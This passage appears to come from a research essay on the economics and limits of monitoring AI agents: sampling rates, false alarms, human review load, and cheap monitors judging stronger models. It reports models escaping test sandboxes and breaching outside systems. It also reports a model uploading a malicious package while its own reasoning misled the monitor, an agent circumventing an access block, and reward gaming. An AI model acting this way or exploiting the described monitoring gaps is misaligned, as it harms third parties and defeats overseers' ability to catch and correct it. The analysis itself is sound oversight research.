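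Asking the opposite question can reveal some of these errors. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so the error can be detected without knowing the right answer. A developer could similarly ask a monitor whether the user authorised an action and, in a separate run, whether the action exceeded what the user authorised. This check misses a monitor that is consistently wrong, so the developer would also need to examine some unanimous verdicts more closely. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes a version of this for factual claims, using outside evidence to check approvals that carry a high risk of shared error. For an agent, that evidence could be the files it changed or the user's actual permissions.

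## How much activity developers actually monitor

Extra verdicts can make a monitor more accurate only on the actions it reads, and developers often check only a sample of their models' traffic, partly to save money. Whether a sample catches bad behaviour depends heavily on how often that behaviour happens.

### What a sample can catch

Let s be the share of actions that a developer picks at random for monitoring, and r the monitor's recall. The chance of catching one particular bad action is s × r, so the chance of missing it is 1 − s × r. If there are n bad actions and the chances are independent, the developer misses all of them with probability (1 − s × r)ⁿ. Therefore

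chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − s × r)ⁿ

With a 25 percent sample and a recall of 80 percent, the chance of catching at least one bad action is 20 percent if there is one, 49 percent if there are three and 59 percent if there are four. The table gives the chances for other sampling rates at the same recall.

| Share of actions read | Chance of catching a single bad action | Bad actions needed for an even chance of a catch | Bad actions needed for a 95% chance |
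|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 1 | 2 |
| 25% | 20% | 4 | 14 |
| 5% | 4% | 17 | 74 |
| 0.2% | 0.16% | 433 | 1,871 |
| 0.02% | 0.016% | 4,332 | 18,722 |

Small samples work well for detecting frequent misconduct. If agents complete 100,000 tasks a day and fake their test results in 1 percent of them, or 1,000 tasks, a 0.2 percent sample has an 80 percent chance of catching at least one case on the first day and a 99 percent chance within three days. Each faked result does limited harm, and once the developer knows about the problem, it can retrain the model or warn its users.

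An agent can delete the only copy of a database in a single action. The same sample has a 0.16 percent chance of catching that action, and the alarm would probably come after the data was gone. To prevent irreversible damage like this, a developer has to review every action that could cause it before the action takes effect.

The formula overestimates the chance of catching repeated misconduct when the monitor's errors are correlated. Suppose a monitor always recognises four-fifths of the kinds of misconduct that agents engage in and never recognises the rest. Its recall is still 80 percent on average, but its chance of catching an agent that repeats one kind of misconduct cannot exceed 80 percent, however often the agent repeats it. With a 25 percent sample and 14 bad actions of the same kind, the chance is 79 percent instead of 95.

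The chance of catching a bad run also depends on whether the developer samples actions or whole trajectories. If one agent takes 50 harmful actions in a single trajectory, a 25 percent sample of actions will almost certainly include several of them, while a 25 percent sample of trajectories has a one-in-four chance of including any. Sampling actions is therefore better at finding a single bad run, but the monitor may need to read the history before each sampled action to understand it, which takes more compute.

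Reducing coverage is usually a worse way to save money than using a cheaper monitor. Claude Opus 5 costs 50 times as much per token as Claude Haiku 5.5, so reading 2 percent of traffic with Opus costs as much as reading all of it with Haiku. If Opus recognises 90 percent of the bad actions it reads, it has a 1.8 percent chance of catching any given one. Haiku would do better if it recognised more than 1.8 percent of them. It would also raise many more false alarms, since it would read 50 times as much, but in a cascade Opus could check whatever Haiku flags.

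### Anthropic's sampling rates in July 2026

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August 2026, assesses the dangers posed by the company's models and describes how it monitored internal use of Claude as of July 15. The following figures come from a security blogger's summary, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A scaffold is the software that lets a model act as an agent, for example by running the commands it writes.

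| Internal traffic | Monitor | What the monitor reads | Share read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent scaffolds | Claude Opus 4.6 | Output only | 100% |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.6 | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls with a significant effect, from common coding scaffolds | Claude Opus 4.8 | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal API traffic with signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.8 | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
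| Everything else | Claude Opus 4.8 | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Both monitors work asynchronously, and the one with full coverage may well cost less to run. In the earlier 100-step example, the agent writes 10,000 of the 90,000 tokens in its record, so a monitor that reads only the agent's output processes 10,000 tokens. A monitor that checks a quarter of the steps, and reads the whole history before each one, processes about 1.1 million tokens, though caching could make many of them cheaper. However, a monitor that reads only the output cannot see what the user asked for or what the agent's tools returned. In the misuse benchmark, monitors that saw only the latest message missed about a fifth of attacks.

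rud.is reports that about half of all tokens from agent scaffolds reach the Opus 4.8 monitor, even though it checks only a quarter of significant tool calls. Each prompt includes the earlier conversation, so a step also reaches the monitor when a later call is sampled. If three significant calls follow a step, the chance that at least one is sampled is 1 − 0.75³, or 58 percent. With ten calls, it is 94 percent. However, the monitor may read the earlier step only as background to the action it has to judge, so this coverage is probably worth less than a direct check.

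Anthropic sampled most heavily where it expected the most danger, but that expectation was partly wrong. According to rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in the traffic it sampled at 0.2 percent.

They presumably include the three incidents described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). While taking hacking tests in an environment built by another company, Claude models reached the real internet and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic later counted six test runs behind these incidents. A 0.2 percent sample of whole runs would have had only a 1.2 percent chance of including any of the six. Sampling individual calls at the same rate would have been more likely to catch part of a run, since each run involved at least ten hours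 of work, but detection would have been likely only if a run contained hundreds of recognisably harmful calls.

In the Risk Report, Anthropic relied partly on its monitoring to argue that it would notice serious misbehaviour. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the company had not noticed these incidents until it reviewed old transcripts, and that it began the review only because of events at OpenAI. The objection is fair when applied to evaluations. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring work had overlooked them. It had watched some high-risk evaluations live, but had generally run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

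Reading everything would not have been enough. Anthropic tested its newer asynchronous monitors, which read a model's chain of thought, on the three incidents. They caught two but missed the worst, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to judge that nobody was being harmed. In the formula, r was close to zero for that incident, so no increase in s could have made up for it.

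### Wider coverage since August

In April, Anthropic said it hoped to improve the coverage of its internal monitoring. On August 31, it announced that its asynchronous monitoring now covered most other forms of internal agent use involving its frontier models. It did not give new sampling rates, so the monitoring could read anything from a small sample of this traffic to all of it. Reading all of the traffic instead of 0.2 percent of it with the same monitor would cost 500 times as much.

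For tests, Anthropic also added a live classifier that looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it finds either, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built a similar classifier for the environments in which it trains models by reinforcement learning (rewarding them for completing tasks), with changes meant to avoid teaching models to evade it. Some high-risk training environments were still on hold at the end of August.

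Anthropic also asked outside organisations to monitor its unreleased models continuously when testing them without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. The monitor, which can be a model or a set of rules, should be given the limits of the test and track the tested model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the tested model goes beyond its permitted targets, the monitor should end the test and alert a person.

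In September, Anthropic reported that its new live monitors reliably caught the kind of behaviour seen in the incidents. The classifiers that protect Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents, and those in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. Anthropic's products therefore already had much of the missing protection, but the company had deliberately left the cybersecurity safeguards off to measure what the models could do.

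### OpenAI's coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it was monitoring 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic with GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model. The monitor received everything the agent had seen and done, including its tool calls and chain of thought. More serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes.

By then the system had run for five months and covered tens of millions of trajectories, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. Reading that much with a top model is expensive but feasible. Belenky and colleagues put the cost of having GPT-5.4 judge a trajectory of about 10,000 tokens at roughly one cent. At that rate, reading 10 million records of 90,000 tokens each would cost about $900,000. OpenAI ran the monitor at its highest reasoning setting, which would raise the cost, but it pays for its own computing rather than paying the list price.

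SecurityBrief New Zealand also reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately raised as a concern, and found others. This is encouraging but weak evidence about the monitor's recall, because the comparison leaves out any misconduct subtle enough that both the monitor and employees missed it.

Even with 99.9 percent coverage, OpenAI could not necessarily prevent 99.9 percent of harmful actions, because an agent can take many actions in 30 minutes. OpenAI has suggested that a faster system might eventually check actions before they take effect.

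OpenAI's much higher figure isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's because it covers only coding agents. The closest match in Anthropic's data is traffic from common agent scaffolds, where Anthropic also read all the output that included extended reasoning, though not the prompts. The main difference on this traffic was that OpenAI's monitor always had the full context.

OpenAI's high monitoring coverage of coding agents also did not prevent problems in its tests. On July 21, it disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. In a letter to Anthropic, US congressman Greg Casar points out that an OpenAI team had observed unauthorised communication by the models in late May, but that nobody had escalated it. He also asks whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic in Anthropic's test environments before July 23. Network logs are another cheap source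 of evidence, since a test that is supposed to be offline should produce no outside traffic.

### Gaps that more money would not close

Developers leave some traffic unread because reading it costs too much, and some because a setting is wrong. Cheaper inference helps only with the first problem. A gap at Anthropic shows how much traffic a wrong setting can leave unread.

From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with Claude and rate its answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even relatively unsophisticated attackers.

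The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so no reviewer received a warning.

Cost does not explain the gap. If the average exchange was 1,000 tokens, all 133 million would contain 133 billion tokens. Haiku 5.5 could read them for about $13,000 at its current price. Haiku 4.5, at ten times that price, would have cost about $133,000, or less than $3 per contractor. Anthropic was already running the classifiers on its other traffic.

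A wrong setting also does more damage than a small sample. A developer that reads 0.2 percent of its traffic will probably eventually catch someone who misuses the model repeatedly. But if s is zero, the formula gives zero for any n, so a contractor could have asked about weapons every day for eleven months without raising an alarm.

Developers could find gaps like this cheaply by checking whether the monitors are running, separately from what they flag. The contractors produced about 400,000 exchanges a day, so a 0.02 percent sample would have contained about 80. If Anthropic had drawn that sample directly from the transcripts and checked each exchange for a classifier score, it would probably have found the problem on the first day. A sample can be too small to catch a harmful act but large enough to show that an entire category of traffic is unmonitored. The sampling has to bypass the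 settings it is testing, or the same mistake could disable both the monitors and the check.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written in that period. Apart from deliberate tests and traffic from Anthropic's own teams, the model flagged 62 transcripts as high risk, and staff who read them found no clearly concerning misuse. The Next Web reports that Anthropic nevertheless now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. That seems right, since this one went unnoticed for almost a year.

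In another Anthropic incident, an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an unmonitored agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic learned of the incident from the deletions. rud.is reports that the company believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this without a record.

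Here too, a monitor such as Haiku 5.5 would have cost a small fraction of what the agents cost. OpenAI's remaining 0.1 percent seems to have a similar cause, since it comes mainly from custom or local setups that aren't connected to the monitoring system. As long as staff can start agents outside the standard system, the price of a monitor has little effect on whether those agents are monitored. A developer can close such gaps by making monitoring a condition of access. Anthropic said in August that it was building controls into its internal inference to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

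### Rereading old logs

A developer that keeps its logs can often go back and read traffic it did not read at the time. Anthropic did this on a very large scale in 2026, after its first attempt missed something.

The first review, in July, covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, so it had agents search for the relevant transcripts. The search overlooked one set, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. That set contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, about seven months earlier. The monitor could not have flagged this incident in July because nobody had given it those transcripts.

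Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, training runs and the logs of subagents (agents that other agents start). It used a two-stage cascade:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses.
2. Claude read the 9.2 million transcripts that the first scan had picked out, or 1.9 percent of the total.

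The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that these results were published on September 9.

The first stage made the search affordable. If the transcripts averaged 10,000 tokens, reading them all with Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about $38 million at list price, while reading only the 9.2 million would cost about $740,000. With Haiku 5.5, the costs would be about $480,000 and $9,200. The real costs could differ a lot, since transcripts vary greatly in length and Anthropic does not pay list prices.

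The saving came from asking a narrow question. An agent can't attack an outside system over the internet without contacting it, and contact usually leaves an address in the log. Agents that quietly wrote flawed code would leave no such marker, so a model would have to read far more of the logs to find them.

Falling prices help more with old logs than with new traffic. A developer's traffic may grow as fast as the price of monitoring falls, but the logs from a given year stay the same size. Suppose a developer can afford to monitor 0.2 percent of this year's traffic, and that the 13-fold annual fall in prices continues and applies to monitors. For the same money, it could monitor 2.6 percent of this year's logs next year, 34 percent the year after, and all of them about two and a half years from now. Monitors available by then may also recognise misconduct that today's would miss.

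By then, however, the harm has happened. Fifteen systems had installed Mythos 5's malicious package, and the model had used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic could only notify those affected, study what had gone wrong and change its training and monitoring. Developers can also use late discoveries to correct their earlier judgements. Because of the contractor gap, Anthropic raised its February assessment of the risk of chemical and biological weapons from very low to low.

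Waiting for prices to fall also delays fixing whatever causes the bad behavior. If a training method produces models that cheat, a developer that discovers this after two years may have trained several generations of models with it. Reading the riskiest traffic immediately and storing the rest to read later makes more sense than postponing all of it.

Developers can only reread logs they have kept. Privacy is a bigger obstacle to keeping them than storage, especially for customers' data. As plain text, 481 million transcripts of 10,000 tokens each would take up only about 20 terabytes. Anthropic intends to apply the 30-day retention on its most capable models even to customers who had arranged for it to keep nothing. rud.is raises the possibility that customers in highly regulated industries will leave as a result.

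Anthropic argues that it should keep the data because some attacks are visible only across many requests. Someone planning a hacking campaign may never send a request that looks harmful by itself. The company has also seen attackers use a customer's stolen account or access key against that customer, and it caught several of these attacks only by comparing requests over time.

Thirty days is long enough to make such connections but too short to benefit much from falling prices. At a rate of 13-fold a year, the price of a given level of performance falls by only about 19 percent in a month. Developers can therefore save the logs of their own agents until a thorough reading becomes cheap, but they can examine most customer traffic only within the thirty days, at close to today's prices.

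## Human review, delay and other costs that do not follow token prices

When a developer monitors all of its traffic, people still have to check at least some of the alarms, and they read no faster when tokens get cheaper. Checking actions before they take effect also makes agents wait, and the monitor sometimes stops harmless work.

### Ten bad trajectories in ten million

Suppose a company's agents produce ten million trajectories a week, and ten of them contain serious misconduct. A monitor reads them all, with a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. The alarms are then

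true alarms = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alarms = 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. If a person spends ten minutes reviewing each alarm, the reviews take about 1,700 hours a week, which is full-time work for 42 people.

If reviewers cost $60 an hour, the company pays them about $100,000 a week. Claude Haiku 5.5 could read all ten million records, at 90,000 tokens each, for about $92,500. If the price of monitoring then fell 13-fold in a year, reading the records would cost about $7,000, but the reviewers would still cost about $100,000.

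A company whose agents cost $1.04 per task could afford that, since it would be spending $10.4 million a week on the agents themselves. Finding 42 people who can tell sabotage from ordinary engineering would probably be harder, and so would keeping them alert when each sees a real case about once every five weeks.

The review workload depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate. Raising recall from 90 to 100 percent would add one alarm a week, while halving the false-positive rate would remove 5,000.

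False alarms also reduce privacy, because reviewers read the work of people who did nothing wrong. OpenAI argues that showing reviewers only interactions that look problematic helps limit this loss of privacy, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). In the example, reviewers would still open 10,000 harmless records a week.

### What a second filter loses

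An obvious way to reduce human review is to have another model check the alarms first. According to Anthropic's April 2026 risk update, one of its monitors flags about 1 percent of the internal traffic it reads, and a second automated stage discards 95 percent of those flags. To test the second stage, staff mixed five transcripts of staged misbehaviour into a day's traffic, and it forwarded four of them.

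The table applies those rates to the example. It assumes that Claude Fable 5.2 rereads each flagged record for 74 cents.

| | People read every alarm | Second filter first |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms that reach people | 10,000 | 500 |
| Bad trajectories that reach people | 9 | 7.2 |
| Review time per week | 1,668 hours | 85 hours |
| Weekly cost of filter and review | $100,000 | $12,500 |

Each week, the filter saves about $87,600 but misses 1.8 bad trajectories. Having people read every alarm instead would therefore cost about $49,000 for each extra bad trajectory found. A company might well pay that to catch an agent sabotaging safety research, but probably not to catch one more faked test result.

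Four out of five is weak evidence, consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 28 to 99 percent. The filter has also missed real cases. Claude Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of jobs on Anthropic's computing clusters, apparently by mistake. The first monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the second stage focuses on the most dangerous kinds of misconduct, and says it would have liked to see these incidents too.

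Anthropic also changes the filters regularly without measuring how each change affects recall. Routinely planting test cases would help measure this, and planting five a week would give reviewers at most five more records to read each week. If a filter sent reviewers 40 of the 50 cases planted over ten weeks, its true recall would probably be between about 66 and 90 percent.

### About fifty cases a week

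Even after discarding 95 percent of the flags, Anthropic has too many left for people to read. A summarising tool therefore picks out the most concerning actions, and researchers review roughly 50 trajectories a week by hand. The website rud.is reports the same number from the August Risk Report.

OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, or roughly 46 a week, from tens of millions of coding trajectories. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI staff triggered many of these alerts while testing the system, and that no real conversation reached the highest severity level.

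At ten minutes each, 50 cases take one person a little over a working day. Neither number is a count of misconduct. Anthropic's tool selects the worst of what it sees, so the number of cases probably reflects how many the researchers have time to review, and might stay near 50 if misconduct doubled. OpenAI's total can rise and fall with its agents' behaviour, but it also depends on where the company sets the boundary between low and moderate severity.

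The monitor in the example would need a false-positive rate of about 4 in a million, compared with 1,000 in a million now, to narrow ten million trajectories to 50 cases with a threshold alone. Monitors are still far from this rate. In the misuse benchmark, most of the monitors running on Gemma 4 had no workable threshold even when they were allowed to flag 2 percent of harmless trajectories. Developers therefore have to filter and rank what they flag, and some real cases will go unreviewed. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure how many it misses in real traffic.

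Spending more on the monitor can increase the amount of flagged material that people have to review. When Anthropic switched to a monitor that reasons before it decides, recall rose from 70 to 93 percent on 69 transcripts in which an agent had completed a hidden side task. The share of ordinary traffic flagged also rose, from 0.3 to 1 percent. The two traffic figures come from different periods, so the monitor may not account for the whole increase, but a developer that pays for extra reasoning should expect to need more filtering or more reviewers.

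### When reviewers stop looking closely

People who review a stream of mostly harmless cases tend to approve them without checking carefully. Anthropic found that users approved about 93 percent of the permission prompts its agents showed them, and paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more.

The 93 percent approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness by itself. If 99 percent of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would have approved 99 percent of them. Anthropic's test with planted commands gives a stronger reason for concern. Paid testers who approved commands by hand stopped less than 14 percent of the dangerous ones.

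Specialist reviewers have similar trouble. Anthropic uses automated monitors to look for flaws in its training environments, such as ways to earn rewards by cheating. A person had to rule on every flagged environment, and by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Anthropic says flaws began to appear faster than it could filter or fix them.

If 60 cases arrive each week and reviewers can handle 50, the backlog will reach 520 after a year, and a new case will wait more than ten weeks for review. Reviewers can also clear a backlog by dismissing cases too quickly. In some instances, Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed flagged environments as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training longer than necessary. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing flags.

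In April, Anthropic dealt with the overload by freezing all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It rebuilt the review process, flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use, and reinstated those only after fixing them. Cheaper monitoring would have lowered the cost of identifying the suspect environments, but the repairs would still have taken about a month.

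### What blocking costs

Even quick asynchronous review can come too late. When Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI during a test, PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. The model continued for several hundred more actions. A monitor like OpenAI's, which reviews an agent's work within 30 minutes of a session ending, would have reported the upload long after the harm was done.

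A blocking monitor could have stopped the upload, but it delays every action it checks. At a hypothetical three seconds per check, checking all 1,881 actions in that run would add 94 minutes. The test runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so adding 94 minutes would lengthen them by about 5 to 16 percent. A person who took a minute to approve each action would add 31 hours. Developers can shorten the wait by checking only actions that could do damage, as Claude Code does, or by using a probe, which finishes at nearly the same time as the model it reads.

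False alarms are usually the larger cost. The two-stage classifier in Claude Code blocks about 0.4 percent of harmless actions. If such errors were independent, a harmless task with 100 checked actions would have a 33 percent chance of at least one wrongful block:

1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33

The effect of a block depends on what happens next. In Claude Code, the agent learns why the classifier refused and can try something else, and Claude Code asks the user for approval only after three refusals in a row. A block therefore usually sets a harmless agent back only a little, but a persistent agent gets more attempts. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incidents with this classifier in place, Mythos 5 often tried similar actions and was blocked again, while Claude Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company.

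The live classifier that Anthropic announced on August 31, 2026 for its tests is much stricter, because a single alarm ends the task. If a classifier like this wrongly flagged 0.4 percent of harmless actions, it would end a third of harmless 100-action tasks. To end only 1 percent of them, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01 percent per action, which would still end 17 percent of harmless runs as long as the Mythos 5 run. Anthropic did not say how often the classifier is wrong or how much delay it adds.

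Anthropic leaves its product classifiers out of cybersecurity tests because they flag so much, so it could not simply have reused them. On the transcripts of the three incidents it studied most closely, the classifiers that block misuse of Claude Fable 5 fired within the first 7,000 tokens, which were still part of the instructions, and flagged more than 40 percent of the model's turns. The August classifier checks only whether the model is leaving the place where it is allowed to work, which probably makes it practical to end a test on a single alarm.

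The longest delays came from lacking an adequate live monitor. After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some stayed closed longer because a person had to review them.

### How much review AI can take over

Very large volumes of transcripts can only be reviewed automatically. Claude read 9.2 million transcripts in Anthropic's search for past incidents. People spending ten minutes on each would have needed 1.5 million hours, or about 770 working years. In the review of contractors' conversations, Claude Sonnet 5 reduced 133 million exchanges to 62 transcripts that staff could read in a day or two.

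These reviews show that models can produce a short list, but it is harder to establish whether the list contains the right cases. Anthropic tried to check this for the models that monitor training and score its behavioural tests. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they chose at random or by other methods that ignored the models' scores. They did not find many important cases that the models had missed.

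Reading trajectories at random works for this purpose only when misconduct is fairly common. In the example with ten bad trajectories in ten million, a researcher who read 500 at random would have a 0.05 percent chance of seeing a bad one.

A reviewing model can also be misled by what the agent wrote about its own actions, as Anthropic's asynchronous monitor was in the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions, roughly the rate at which an earlier version flagged ordinary traffic. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and showed the monitor only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, it flagged about 50 percent.

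Removing the reasoning would not work in every case. In another of the incidents, an internal research model remarked on the harm it was causing, and the monitor flagged the incident only because of those remarks. It flagged nothing when given the tool calls and results alone. A developer could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and send reviewers anything that either run flags. With cheap models the extra run costs little, but reviewers would also have to check the extra false alarms.

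Models also do much of the investigating. In its study of the incidents, Anthropic used models to classify thousands of pieces of evidence, for example by whether Mythos 5 had treated a result as coming from the real internet. Researchers designed these classifiers and read the flagged outputs, but they could not check everything. They trusted comparisons between conditions more than any single rate, because an error that affects both conditions equally mostly cancels out.

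### Deciding what to do about a confirmed case

People may agree on what an agent did but disagree about why. On July 30, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures because the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated. After weeks of further work, it concluded that the models had acted recklessly and that their reasoning had been biased towards that belief. It also said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. Operational failures mainly require better test environments, while biased reasoning and recklessness also require changes in training.

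The cause of an agent's misbehaviour can lie with its developer, as a case at OpenAI shows. After an agent met an "access denied" error, it tried several ways around it, including hiding suspicious content and splitting a forbidden task into smaller steps, before switching to a permitted approach. IT Brief UK reports that the wording of OpenAI's instructions had encouraged this. OpenAI rewrote them, which made such incidents less frequent but did not end them. A reviewer who saw only the agent's behaviour might have recommended retraining the model rather than changing the instructions.

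Some responses are also far more disruptive than others. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs that it was learning to game its rewards. In other cases the right response might be to undo one action, search for similar ones, add a security measure or tell the public. Anthropic says it is more likely to set up a well-staffed investigation for a major problem, and less likely to pursue a rare failure with no clear path to serious harm. A model could recommend any of these responses, but someone with authority over the training schedule has to accept the lost training, and if an agent has entered outsiders' systems, someone has to answer to them.

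Another reason to keep people in charge of this stage is that the investigating model may be closely related to the suspected model, or even the same model, and could share its faults. At Anthropic, people do most of the research into incidents and discuss at least some of it in person, so they would probably notice if a model tampered with their messages. The company has not measured how good these investigations are, and it warns that they may miss subtle problems when the evidence is ambiguous.

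Human review takes time that cheap inference barely reduces. Anthropic's four incidents involved only seven test runs, but METR's independent investigation of them is due to last eight weeks, with an option to extend it.

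## Whether a cheap monitor can judge a more capable system

People can review only a few dozen cases a week, so developers depend on models to judge nearly everything their agents do. The cheapest models are also the least capable, and they may not recognise when an agent does something wrong.

### How far behind a monitor can be

Epoch's 13-fold yearly fall in price applies to a fixed level of ability, so monitoring would soon cost almost nothing if today's monitors remained good enough. But agents keep improving, and their monitors may have to improve too. If a monitor works only when it is at most a year behind the agent it watches, the developer needs a better monitor every year and always pays the current price for the previous year's best ability.

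A second copy of Claude Fable 5.2 costs 71 percent of the agent's bill for one full reading. If top models stay at the same price while each level of ability becomes 13 times cheaper a year, a monitor that is L years behind has

overhead = 71% / 13^L

| Monitor's lag behind the agent | Overhead |
|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| 6 months | 20% |
| 1 year | 5.5% |
| 2 years | 0.4% |

The formula does not depend on the date, so the overhead would stay the same however far prices fell. The figures are rough. Epoch found that the price of an ability falls about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it. If that rate lasted a full year, the overhead with a one-year lag would be about 1 percent. Either way, the cost of good monitoring depends mostly on how long a lag developers can safely accept.

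### Checking compared with doing

Checking an answer often takes less skill than producing it. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take years of computation, while confirming them takes one multiplication. Similarly, a monitor doesn't need to be able to build a database to detect that an agent is deleting one without permission, because it can compare the agent's actions with the user's request. It may also need to catch only one step of a long plan.

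Models can also correctly classify a question as harmful and still answer it. In tests in early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30 percent of the questions it had correctly classified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half.

Checking is easy only when the checker knows what to look for. Multiplying the proposed factors of a number is enough to check them because a right answer has a simple definition. A monitor has to judge whether a long record contains anything harmful, and no single test can determine that. An agent that writes 2,000 lines of code with one deliberate flaw can put the flaw anywhere, so the monitor has to understand every line well enough to find it.

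How far a cheap monitor's capability can acceptably lag behind the agent's probably depends on the kind of misconduct. The monitor may still detect deleted files and forbidden network connections long after the agent's work has become too advanced for it to follow. But to find a subtle error in research, it may need to be nearly as good at research as the agent.

### Oversight as a contest

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how success depends on the difference in ability. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misconduct, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Language models played both roles against each other, and their win rates gave each model an Elo rating in each role. Elo ratings come from chess and convert a difference in points into a chance of winning:

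Guard's chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

The Guard has a 50 percent chance of winning when the ratings are equal, a 24 percent chance when it is 200 points behind, and a 9 percent chance when it is 400 points behind.

Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They assumed that skill in a role depends on general ability in three phases. Skill stays flat while a model is too weak to play the game, then rises in a straight line, then levels off when no further improvement is possible, as with perfect players of noughts and crosses. Results from a simple counting game fit this pattern, though some weaker models deviated from it.

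In the four oversight games, the two roles benefited very differently from general ability.

| Guard's task | Guard's skill as ability rises | Houdini's skill as ability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Find the hidden opponent in a group | Rises faster | Rises |
| Judge a debate | Rises | Flat |
| Find a hidden fault in a program | Nearly flat | Rises steeply |
| Stop an AI from escaping, in a role-played story | Rises | Mostly flat |

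These slopes determine how a monitor's chance of success changes if it stays a fixed distance behind its agent in general ability. A slope of 0.5 means that a model gains half a point of skill in that role for each point of general ability. The next table assumes that the monitor is always 200 points weaker than the agent in general ability, and that it would now be evenly matched against an agent of its own ability. It uses the Elo formula to show the monitor's chance of success now and after both models have gained 400 points.

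| Slope for detecting | Slope for hiding | Chance now | Chance after both gain 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 36% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 24% | 9% |

In the last row, the monitor becomes less effective even though it improves as fast as the agent, so a lag that is safe this year could be too long in two years.

The programming game looks most like that row, but it is less alarming than the slopes suggest. Stronger Houdinis won more often mainly because more of their faulty programs worked apart from the fault. Among the programs that worked, those from stronger models were no more likely to get past the Guard. Even the strongest Houdinis won only about half their games against the weakest Guards.

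A developer could also bridge a large capability gap in steps, with a trusted weak model checking a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the gap is 400 points, both slopes are 1, and a Guard would be 300 points ahead of a Houdini of equal general ability. Oversight then succeeds 36 percent of the time with one step, 41 percent with two 200-point steps (64 percent for each), and 38 percent with three steps. Without the 300-point advantage, it succeeds 9 percent of the time with one step and 6 percent with two, so extra steps help only where the Guard already has an advantage on the task.

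Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of success at a 400-point gap, using the slopes from their experiments and the best number of steps for each game. The chance was 13.5 percent in the group game, 10.0 percent for faulty programs and 9.4 percent for the escape story. It was 51.7 percent for debate, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Most of these chances fell further as the gap widened.

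The percentages are weak evidence about any real monitor. Engels and colleagues instructed the models to deceive instead of training them to, and the faults in the programs were simpler than real ones. A 400-point gap is also very wide, since people would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven. The large differences in slope between tasks are more useful, because a developer can measure the slopes for its own monitors and agents.

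### Better methods or better monitors

If a stronger monitor costs too much, the developer can try to use a weak one more effectively. *No One Monitor Fits All* (2026) compared five ways of using a monitor, including direct reading, interrogation and debate, across five monitor models and two types of agent task.

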